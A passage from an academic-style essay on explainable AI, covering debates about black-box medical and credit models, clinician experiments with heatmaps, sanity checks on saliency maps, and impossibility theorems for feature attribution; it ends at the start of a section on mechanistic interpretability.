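In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that when people know little about the causes at work, as in much of medicine, explaining how a result comes about can matter less than getting it and checking that it is right. His examples include aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium, which steadies people's moods though doctors still aren't sure why.

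Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, add that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe and rely on FDA approval and other experts' scrutiny. The researchers think doctors could trust AI devices on similar grounds, and they want the FDA to put more weight on well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. The trials should measure how a device performs in the hands of its intended users, since a doctor may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. In 2021 most AI devices had reached the US market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. The proposal would therefore demand much more of a manufacturer than a rule requiring a heatmap, which software can draw in seconds.

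Babic and colleagues also think requiring explanations could do harm, because post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how a system works. Doctors, like everyone else, tend to turn fragments into a neat story, and medicine has a long history of treatments that seemed to make sense but failed when tested. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They doubt that current methods can justify trust in a decision about one patient, and instead recommend thorough validation on new patients, both from the hospitals that supplied the training data and from elsewhere.

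A model is less stable than a tablet, though. Aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, but a network may work well with one hospital's scanners and badly with another's, and its maker may update it next month. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls the strategy of trusting a model because of its tested reliability "reliabilism". In his view, opacity is a problem only if it interferes with making sure that a model works on new patients or with helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. A regulator that relies on trials would have to keep monitoring a model after approving it and retest it when the maker changes it.

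It would also need results for separate groups. Suppose a model is right about 92% of one group of 9,000 patients and 72% of another group of 1,000. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which hides the 28% error rate in the smaller group. The FDA's draft guidance already recommends reporting performance by patient group. But those figures can also mislead if the test records contain the same bias as the model. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gives the example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model could learn from such data that women have a lower risk, and a test that used the same records would count the model as correct whenever it repeated the doctors' mistake.

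Researchers can test a system in use without knowing how its model works. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* covers 9,938 patients at one US academic hospital, where a model helped staff spot patients who were getting worse. The risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac or respiratory arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower for patients exposed to the intervention. However, this was a cohort study, not a randomised trial, and two of the three events are decisions by staff, whose behaviour the system was meant to change.

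A special report in *JAMA*, summarised by Medical Economics (2025), found that AI is already part of nearly every layer of health care, but that evidence of its real-world value remains relatively scarce. A hospital that dismisses explanations because it considers testing better may not have tested its own systems.

### What a legal duty to explain would have to achieve

The philosopher and statistician Boris Babic and the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, who both co-wrote the 2021 article, later extended its criticism from medicine to law. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) say they think an explanation should meet three conditions to justify a legal requirement. It should help the person decide what to do next, give the actual reasons for the decision, and provide a basis for judging whether anyone deserves blame. They argue that post-hoc explanations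 often do none of these.

Their main example is an imaginary law school that judges applicants only on an admission test score (at most 180) and a college grade average (at most 4.0). A small neural network draws a curved boundary between the applicants it admits and those it rejects. The school explains the network with a straight line that approximates the curve. Near a score of 165 and an average of 3.6, the line and the curve almost coincide, so the line is a good guide. But for a rejected applicant with a score of 175, the line gives a minimum average of about 3.0, while the network requires at least 3.4. If she plans her next application around the line, the school may well reject her again.

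The school could fit a new line around each applicant, as LIME does. Babic and Cohen think this shows the explanations are insincere. In their example, two rejected applicants are given different lines, and each applicant's line would have admitted the other. If the two compare rejection letters, they will realise the school can't have applied both lines to everybody.

Babic and Cohen compare this with a prisoner who asks a judge's clerk why the judge refused him parole. The clerk doesn't know, so he looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that this was the reason. If the successful prisoners had all worn blue T-shirts, that would have fitted the decisions equally well, and the clerk would rule it out only because he already knows something about judges. Babic and Cohen call the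 clerk's answer a "moral sedative" because it calms the prisoner without telling him why he was refused parole.

The comparison fits ProPublica's surrogate for COMPAS better than it fits LIME. The clerk has only one morning's decisions to work from, whereas LIME changes the inputs and runs the model again, which is like asking the judge to decide the same case with the prisoner in a different shirt. If the shirt doesn't affect the decision, LIME should give it a weight near zero. LIME's weights can still mislead people about larger changes, as the law school's line does, but the method provides a way to distinguish inputs that affect the model's decisions from those that merely coincide with them.

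The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose view Babic and Cohen discuss at length, argues instead that a bank owes a refused applicant a legitimate justification. This needn't be the reason that actually led to the refusal. If the applicant's income and credit score were both too low, the bank could give either. Judges already have this freedom in practice, since an appeal court reviews a judge's written reasons and doesn't try to find out what actually led to her decision.

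Babic and Cohen reply that the law tolerates this from judges because people can't reliably know their own motives. A company that uses a readable model doesn't need the same tolerance, because it can state exactly how the inputs produced the result. They also imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, which he never mentions when sentencing white defendants. Each justification is acceptable on its own, but the pattern is discriminatory. Hadfield's position wouldn't satisfy US credit law, at least, because Regulation B requires creditors to give the factors they actually considered or scored.

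The third purpose, blame, depends on the second. Suppose a patient reads in an explanation that she ranked low for a kidney partly because of her gender. She may condemn the hospital for using a sexist system, but if the explanation is unfaithful, she could be blaming the hospital for something the model didn't do. An unfaithful explanation could also hide real sexism.

Babic and Cohen have doubts about explanations, but their position is close to Rudin's. They want a strong presumption in favour of readable models, which an organisation could overcome with evidence that an opaque one suits the task better. They reject a general ban on opaque models because it could reduce accuracy and hold back innovation. However, they would accept a readable model for allocating organs and for criminal justice even if it were less accurate. The call for clinical trials comes from the 2021 article on health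 care, and their 2023 article doesn't propose trials or reporting by group as the replacement for explanations.

Their argument also does little to undermine counterfactuals, since they limit it to LIME and similar methods. If the law school tried different grades on the real network, it could tell the applicant with a score of 175 that she needed grades of 3.4. In 2021, Babic and colleagues similarly suggested letting people ask for a system's output on altered inputs. Their example is a decision aid that a doctor and expectant parents use together to see how various uncertainties change the risks and benefits of resuscitating an extremely premature baby. The parents choose which counterfactuals to ask for. If loan applicants could do the same, the lender could not simply pick the most convenient one to give them.

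### What clinicians do with a heatmap

Regulators who ask for explanations partly hope that a doctor who sees what a model relied on will notice when the model is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

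Each clinician first saw two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
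| Standard model | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard model with heatmap | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with heatmap | 9.1 points lower |

When clinicians used the biased models, heatmaps improved their accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

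The heatmaps showed the problem. One highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Unfaithfulness can't explain this error, because the heatmap had highlighted the irrelevant part of the image. To avoid the error, the clinicians also had to realise what the highlighted bones implied about the model and be willing to overrule it.

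The graduate students in Ribeiro's wolf and husky experiment made much better use of LIME's explanations. But they knew machine learning and were asked to judge the classifier, while the clinicians had to diagnose a patient. Although the student experiment was small, the contrast suggests that heatmaps may be more useful for auditing a model than for making a diagnosis.

Other experiments on doctors have found small benefits or none. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), the AI's predictions raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations that resembled a dermatologist's reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy, but it did increase trust and confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9%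 with predictions alone to 82.7%. Explanations helped 34 of them, made no difference to 22, and made 20 less accurate.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the increase from adding the heatmap wasn't statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps as easy to understand and trustworthy, but the study was a survey, so it couldn't show whether the heatmaps improved diagnoses.

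A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which wasn't limited to medicine, also found that adding explanations to an AI's predictions had no effect on people's performance. In Jabbour's study, the biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by several times more than the heatmaps restored. These experiments give regulators little reason to treat a heatmap as a safeguard against a faulty model.

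### What an explanation does to someone who has lost

The effect on trust may matter more when the recipient is deciding whether to challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The results below come from UCD Smurfit School's announcement, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026). All the scales run to seven points.

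| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable (cognitive trust) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process (affective trust) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The changes are large, but the announcement's title overstates them. If the scales start at one, as seven-point scales usually do, cognitive trust ended just above the midpoint and affective trust stayed below it. On average, people in every group were still more inclined to appeal than not.

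The court decision was imaginary, so there was presumably no real system for the explanations to describe. Participants had nothing to check the explanations against, but their trust still increased. The announcement includes no comparison between true and false explanations, but participants would have had no way to tell them apart. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust to people feeling that the court respected them when it gave an explanation. A courteous explanation could have that effect whether or not it was faithful.

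Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and 60% of the losers would appeal if they got no explanation. An unfaithful explanation reduces that to 45% for good and bad cases alike, so 450 people appeal, including 45 of the 100 with a good case. A faithful explanation might also lead to 450 appeals, but 90 of them could come from people with a good case, because it helped them find the mistake. Appeals would fall by the same amount either way, so the court couldn't treat the fall as evidence that its explanations were good.

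An unfaithful explanation can therefore do more damage than none, since people who received nothing would have remained suspicious. This supports Babic and Cohen's worry that explanations can act as sedatives. Courts still have reason to explain their decisions, because people who lose a case have good reason to want both respect and an accurate account. But a company or court that measures only recipients' satisfaction has an incentive to write soothing explanations.

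### Average accuracy and the person contesting one decision

The usual objection to relying on testing is that it shows only how often a system is right, and a person contesting a decision needs to know about her own case. Suppose a credit model is right about 95% of applicants, and the lender refuses a woman because a credit bureau confused her file with that of someone with the same name who had defaulted. The model processed the file correctly and would still pass a validation study. She can find the mistake only if the lender tells her that a default counted against her. Similarly, good average results wouldn't have let any of the Houston teachers check their own scores.

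The comparison with medicines is weaker here too. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing how it works can often see whether the patient improves, and can stop the drug if he doesn't. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid the loan. Its repayment records come mostly from people it accepted, so it has the least evidence about those it refused, who are the most likely to complain. If a judge jails a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have committed a crime that year if released.

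The reason for a decision can also make it unlawful. A patient has no complaint about which chemical process aspirin relieves his pain through, but a lender that refuses loans to women because of their sex is discriminating even if its predictions are accurate.

Testing can expose some discrimination that individual explanations miss. In Babic and Cohen's example, a racist judge gives an acceptable reason in every case, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares his sentences. Likewise, a hundred women refused loans might each receive a letter that accurately gives short employment as the reason, without learning that the lender's model overestimates their risk because they took time off to raise children. A supervisor with repayment records for men and women could detect this overestimate, at least among the borrowers the lender accepted.

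Babic and colleagues accept part of the reply. They limited their argument mainly to health care, and even there they make an exception for decisions about sharing scarce resources. They would put accuracy ahead of understanding when a network detects irregular heart rhythms. But when a system predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they want a readable model with rules set in advance, even if it is less accurate. Patients who are denied a machine have a claim to know the rules, because someone else got it. Decisions about loans, bail and welfare benefits are more like allocating dialysis machines than detecting irregular heart rhythms.

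### Combining the two demands

*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) proposes minimum standards of explanation that vary with the clinical situation and its risks. Doctors and patients should be able to understand what the model's output means for the patient's care, but the explanation needn't be exhaustive. This could work alongside a trial, which would show that the device helps patients, while the explanation would help a patient understand how her doctor used it. However, what counts as a sufficient explanation is unclear until a regulator sets the minimum for a particular use. Patients may also want things that explanation methods don't supply. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests.

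Regulators could also test explanations the way they test the rest of the device. If a manufacturer claims that its heatmap helps doctors catch errors, it could run an experiment like Jabbour's, in which some doctors see only the model's predictions and others also see the heatmap, and include cases where the model is wrong. Without those cases, the manufacturer could show that doctors like the heatmap and do slightly better with it, but not that it helps them catch the model's errors. Whether the heatmap is faithful to the model would still have to be tested on the model itself.

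Test results can also help an individual if the company tells her how they apply to her. Suppose a lender has validated its model only on people with at least two years of credit history. An applicant with six months of history could cite that limit when asking for a human review, even if she knew nothing about the model's calculations. The lender could also tell her the error rate for similar applicants, although someone would have to decide who counts as similar, and the rate for a very small group would be unreliable.

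Babic and colleagues suggest letting people try different inputs, which could also work outside hospitals. A lender might object that unlimited attempts would let people game the system or copy its model, but limiting each applicant to a dozen could address much of that concern. The applicant with both flags would need only two attempts, removing a different flag in each.

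## Whether heatmaps and surrogates reflect what the model does

The view that attributions give adequate reasons depends most on whether they reflect what the model does. A lender that ranks its reasons with SHAP will send customers false reasons if the ranking doesn't match its model. Rudin's case against post-hoc explanations depends on many of them being unreliable, though her evidence that readable models predict about as well as opaque ones does not. Supporters of mechanistic explanation would find it harder to justify long work on a circuit if a heatmap already gave a faithful account. Faithfulness matters least to people who put testing first, since even a perfect heatmap wouldn't show that a device helps patients.

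No one knows the correct heatmap for a network that is too large to read, so researchers have had to test heatmap methods indirectly.

### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

A heatmap that explains a network should at least depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers. They started with the layer nearest the output and continued until no learned weights were left, redrawing the heatmaps at each stage. A fully randomised network can't recognise a bird, so if its heatmap of a bird looks the same as the trained network's, the heatmap can't be explaining how the trained network recognised the bird.

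Maps of plain derivatives, the kind Simonyan and colleagues proposed, and Grad-CAM maps changed a great deal, but Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed. Guided Backpropagation also computes derivatives, but it discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the maps crisper. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, failed in the same way.

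Integrated Gradients adds up the derivatives along a path from a baseline image, usually a blank one, to the real image. After several stages of scrambling, its maps still showed the outline of the bird, but the signs were no longer related to the original ones, so pixels that had counted towards "bird" were now about as likely to count against it. A viewer who saw only each pixel's brightness would have missed this change.

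Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks could only memorise which label went with which image, and did so for more than 95% of the training set. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the digit's shape had led to the answer. The medical equivalent would be a heatmap of a CT scan that looks the same whether the network was trained on real diagnoses or randomly assigned ones.

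The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. People find outlines convincing because they would also look at the outline of a bird. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that nobody can judge these methods by eye.

Critics have since shown that the test is harder to interpret than it first appeared. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld objected to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a sensible heatmap would highlight it whether the network was trained or random. They designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on something different from a random one, and on those tasks Guided Backpropagation's maps changed as they should.

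Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the scoring. Researchers often compare the maps from before and after scrambling, $A$ and $B$, using a measure of similarity called SSIM. For each patch of the image, one factor in the score is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ measures how much the two patches vary together, $\mathrm{var}$ is the variance of each patch, and $c$ is a constant. A low score counts as a pass. If a program ignored the network and filled both maps with unrelated random dots, $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ would be about zero and the score close to the lowest possible, so the program would pass. This gives noisy methods an advantage over clean ones.

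A faithful heatmap should stay partly the same after someone scrambles a network's later layers. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights, so the heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after the scrambling. Binder and colleagues also blurred the parts of images that heatmaps rated as important, to see whether the network's score fell accordingly. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better on that test than plain derivatives or Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their ranking on the scrambling test.

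*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the test's results depended on how the researchers randomised the weights, although methods that leave the derivatives unmodified did respond to randomisation. Researchers still use the test on new designs. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the heatmaps of a network built to be easier to interpret changed greatly when its weights were random. That result rules out one fault, but it does not show that the heatmaps reflect what the network does, because a map of random dots would also have changed.

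None of the critics disputes that a heatmap can't explain a model it doesn't depend on. A failed scrambling test can therefore raise a serious doubt about a method, which its user should have to answer, but a pass is very weak evidence of faithfulness. The result also applies only to the network and task tested, so a hospital can't rely on Grad-CAM having passed on photographs of birds in 2018.

### Heatmaps against radiologists

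In 2022, a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta compared seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, with human experts. The comparison covered ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays, such as lung lesions and enlarged hearts, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods consistently did worse than radiologists. The team concluded that the maps weren't yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

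*Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which reuses the team's data, describes the comparison. Expert radiologists outlined each finding on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Three other radiologists then marked the same X-rays to show how well people agree with the outlines. On one measure, a heatmap scores a hit if its most representative point falls inside the outline, and researchers score the radiologists' points the same way.

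Newer results are no better. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a transformer, ViT-B/16. On 520 findings from Stanford that radiologists had also marked, the brightest point fell inside the finding's outline for 57.5% of DenseNet-121's maps and 38.1% of ViT-B/16's. Radiologists hit the outline 88.8% of the time. The networks' 95% confidence intervals, about four points either side, are far below the radiologists' figure.

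The study also gives hit rates for larger sets of annotated findings from three datasets, one internal (NIH) and two external.

| Source of the X-rays | Findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center, US | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Stanford Hospital, US | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% |
| Two hospitals in Vietnam | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% |

These rows aren't strictly comparable, because the Stanford radiologists drew detailed outlines and the others drew boxes. The results also varied by condition. At NIH, DenseNet-121's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time, but this is an easy test because the heart is large and nearly always in the same place. A program that always marked the middle of the chest, without using the network, would presumably do well too.

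A heatmap also needs only one point in the right place to score a hit. *SHAMSUL* (2023) found that the regions Grad-CAM highlighted on chest X-rays were often much broader than the areas experts had marked. A doctor could therefore see a map that scored a hit but highlighted most of a lung.

How closely heatmaps appear to match experts' attention can depend on the measure used. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used eye-tracking to record where radiologists looked. On one measure, a model's maps matched a radiologist's gaze almost as well as another radiologist's gaze did. On a different measure, the radiologists agreed with each other much better than the maps agreed with them.

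All of these comparisons measure whether a heatmap highlights the area an expert would, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Suppose a network relies on the diseased area in 60 of 100 X-rays and on something irrelevant, such as the word "portable", in the other 40. A perfectly faithful heatmap would score 60 hits. A program that highlighted whatever looked most abnormal, without using the network at all, might score 90. The benchmark would rank that program higher, although only the faithful heatmap would let the hospital discover the fault.

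DenseNet-121's 57.5% hit rate therefore has at least two possible explanations. Grad-CAM may have misidentified the regions the network relied on, or it may have identified them correctly and the network relied on the wrong regions. The hit rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a doctor who used these maps to locate disease would have looked in the wrong place for more than two in five of the findings.

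### When methods disagree

A supervisor who can't check one method against the truth might run several and compare them, but the methods often disagree, which Krishna and others named the "disagreement problem". Binder and colleagues also observe that different methods' scores for the same model tend to differ significantly.

Methods can disagree even when each is correct. Imagine a lender whose model adds 1 to the risk score for each late payment up to a maximum of 3, and 0.5 for each recent credit inquiry. An applicant has six late payments and four inquiries:

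| | Late payments | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative (effect of a small change) | 0 | **0.5** |
| Shapley value (compared with none of either) | **3** | 2 |

Having one fewer late payment would not change her score, because she is well past the maximum, so the derivative ranks inquiries as the main factor. Removing all six late payments would lower her score by 3, so the Shapley value ranks late payments first. A lender that says "late payments mattered most" has to specify which measure it is using, because the usual bar chart doesn't show this.

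Disagreements between tools matter less when they concern variables that measure nearly the same thing. After grouping such variables, Blattner and Spiess found that high-fidelity tools mostly agreed. However, agreement doesn't prove that the methods are informative, since the derivative, the Shapley value and the surrogate also agreed about the both-flags lender.

Related variables cause a further problem when the lender retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when some features are collinear, meaning that one can be calculated as a weighted sum of the others, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order). They describe the ranking of a collinear pair as a coin flip. Suppose a credit file records the same debts in pounds and in pence. One training run may put all the weight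 on pounds and the next all of it on pence. A faithful ranking of the inputs would then have to change, even though the two models make identical decisions.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over many trained models. In the pounds and pence example, the average would give each version half the weight every time. That helps a bank learn what matters in its data, but it may not describe the model that refused the applicant. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so a lender couldn't simply copy the average into a letter. The lender could instead group the two inputs as "existing debts", a description that would be true of every model in the collection.

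### Surrogates that nobody checks

A surrogate can also miss a change in the model's behaviour just beyond the case it explains. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, a newsletter article on AI assurance, gives the example of a medical model in which two blood markers interact with a patient's age. Suppose the interaction starts at 70 and the patient is 69. If few of the variants LIME generates are over 70, the surrogate will miss the interaction, and a doctor looking at the chart will get no warning that the model will assess this patient differently at 70.

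More variants would help with that error. LIME's software can also estimate how badly the surrogate fits, as Ribeiro and colleagues noted. But the article says people rarely measure this in practice, and the standard LIME chart doesn't show it.

SHAP doesn't always have this weakness. For models made of decision trees, which many lenders use, a version called TreeSHAP computes the values exactly without fitting a surrogate. A Bayesian version of SHAP gives the uncertainty in its estimates. Even exact values still depend on the choice of baseline.

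Using numbers from inside the network doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Transformers calculate "attention weights", which determine how much each part of the input contributes at each step, and companies sometimes display them as a heatmap. The article reports a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues that tested whether inputs with high attention pushed the output in the direction a reader would assume. Depending on the network and data, 28% to 48% of them pushed it the other way. Weighting the attention by derivatives reduced this to under 10%, but raw attention maps are still common.

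### Tasks with a known answer

The most direct evidence comes from tasks in which researchers know what the network must rely on. In their criticism of the scrambling test, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, and both were right 99% of the time. The heatmaps highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, so an auditor could have used them to tell which network was which.

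Yona and Greenfeld also made pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one of the two determined the label. The trained network labeled about 77% of the pairs correctly. Heatmaps from both plain derivatives and Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, correctly highlighted the espresso and not the baboon. However, Yona and Greenfeld present example pictures instead of an error rate, so a court couldn't use the experiment to determine how often such maps are wrong.

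In two experiments described earlier, the researchers also knew which shortcut the model used. LIME highlighted the snow in images given to Ribeiro's classifier of wolves and huskies, and a heatmap in Jabbour's study highlighted bones when the researchers had trained the model to rely on age. So attributions can find a planted shortcut, at least when it occupies its own part of the image.

Many real shortcuts are spread across the whole image. If one hospital has sicker patients and a scanner that produces slightly darker images, a network could learn to diagnose disease from overall darkness. A heatmap could still light up the lungs, where a doctor would expect it to, and nothing in it would suggest that darkness was the reason for the diagnosis. Tests with planted shortcuts also make a method look better than it is if the people judging the heatmap already know what the shortcut is.

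It can be unclear what a correct attribution is. Suppose the income on a loan application includes a regional allowance that is unrelated to whether people repay. A good model might subtract the allowance to find the applicant's basic pay. An expert who thinks an attribution should name only facts that predict default would say the allowance should get no weight. But the model uses the allowance, so an attribution that left it out would be unfaithful. Benchmark designers have to decide which standard applies before anyone can interpret the scores.

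### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what some of the most popular methods can show. If a model could have almost any shape, using its SHAP values for an applicant to predict how it would respond if something about her changed may be no better than guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method $\Phi$ is *complete* if its attributions for a model $f$ and an input $x$ add up to the difference between the output and the average output:

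$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

It is *linear* if combining two models in some proportion combines their attributions in the same proportion.

Neither property says much about what happens near the applicant. Consider two models that use only the percentage of available credit that people are using. Five levels are equally common, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is 0.5 or more:

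| Credit in use | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the rising model | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.5** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Risk in the jagged model | 0.1 | 0.6 | **0.5** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

An applicant using 60% has a risk of 0.5 in both models, and the average is 0.4. Because there is only one feature, a complete method must attribute the whole 0.1 difference to it in both models. If she reduces her use to 50%, the rising model accepts her but the jagged model still refuses her. If she increases it to 70%, the jagged model accepts her.

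Now suppose an analyst wants to use attributions to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour near $x$, such as a risk that falls when the applicant uses less credit. Any rule $h$ for doing so has a sensitivity, the chance that it correctly reports the behaviour, and a specificity, the chance that it correctly reports its absence. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. The theorem states that for a complete and linear method,

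$$\text{sensitivity}(h) + \text{specificity}(h) \le 1$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin also gets a total of 1 (0.5 plus 0.5). In the credit example, the analyst sees the same attribution, 0.1, for both models. If she answers "using less would help" with probability $p$, she is right about the rising model with probability $p$ and about the jagged one with probability $1-p$, so the total is 1 whatever $p$ is.

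The two lenders have the same problem, since their Shapley values are identical. The theorem as stated doesn't apply to them, because the flags are yes or no and it assumes inputs that are continuous or at least take more than a few values.

The theorem has two limits that matter for regulation. It covers the worst case, so it doesn't establish that SHAP misleads people about a typical credit model. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to include shapes like the jagged one. Neural networks are easily that flexible, but a lender can rule out the jagged model by training its network so that more credit use never lowers the predicted risk, much as Nair and colleagues did with late payments. The applicant would then know from the constraint that using more credit couldn't help her, and the SHAP values would add nothing on that point.

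The theorem doesn't cover plain derivatives and Grad-CAM because they aren't complete, but that isn't evidence in their favour. It also doesn't apply to running the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once someone defines exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly can do better than many complicated attribution methods. In the credit example, the applicant could have learned everything the attribution couldn't show from two runs, at 50% and 70%.

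### What attributions can be relied on for

Heatmaps and surrogates are most useful as leads for further testing. An X-ray can have a million pixels, and nobody can test every way of altering them, so an auditor can start by altering the area that a heatmap highlights.

The case for attributions is weaker when the application form is short. Suppose a lender's model has 30 inputs and the lender picks one acceptable alternative value for each. Changing each input alone takes 30 runs, and changing every pair takes another 435. The total of 465 is fewer than the 500 runs SHAP needs by default, and the results list which single changes and pairs of changes would have reversed the refusal. The list could still miss a reversal that needs three changes or a different value, but everything on it would be true of the model. SHAP is still more useful for the lender's own staff, who may want a summary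 of thousands of decisions at once.

An attribution can't establish that an input had no effect on a decision. An applicant who suspects that her postcode counted against her shouldn't have to accept a chart that ranks postcode tenth as proof that it didn't. The attribution method may have assigned the postcode's effect to a related input, or used the average for her own area as the baseline, which could hide the effect.

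Attributions are also a poor substitute for measuring discrimination. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a language model specialised in legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights applicants had alleged a state violated. They then added a training method meant to reduce stereotyping. It didn't reduce the differences in how the model treated demographic groups, but in all five training runs the words SHAP picked out became worse at reproducing the model's predictions on their own. An auditor who saw the explanations change might have thought the model's fairness had changed too. The paper also cites earlier work on hate speech in which explanations could flag individual biased predictions but were unreliable for choosing the fairest of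 several models.

A company can make a biased model produce attributions that look harmless, so a supervisor shouldn't accept attributions from the company under investigation as evidence that its model is fair.

Better evidence could justify relying on attributions for more than this. In the most useful experiment, researchers would plant several kinds of dependence in realistic credit and medical models, including dependence on features with no location, such as overall darkness, and on combinations, as in the both-flags rule. Analysts who didn't know what had been planted would look for it, some using attributions and others only rerunning the model, with the same number of runs for each group. If the attribution group found more of the planted dependences and raised no more false alarms, a regulator could treat that attribution method as reliable for that kind of model. A higher hit rate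 against radiologists' outlines wouldn't be enough, because a program that never used the network could achieve it.

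## Whether two analysts would find the same mechanism

Suppose the court lets both sides in the refused borrower's lawsuit examine the lender's network. Her expert traces the refusal to a circuit in the early layers, and the lender's expert traces it to one in the late layers. If both used published methods, the judge is no better off than with two conflicting heatmaps.

A mechanistic explanation can replace a heatmap as evidence only if competent analysts who look for the network's steps reach compatible accounts of them. Supporters of mechanistic explanation expect more agreement than heatmaps give, since the steps are the same whoever describes them.

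### One model, 15,840 analyses

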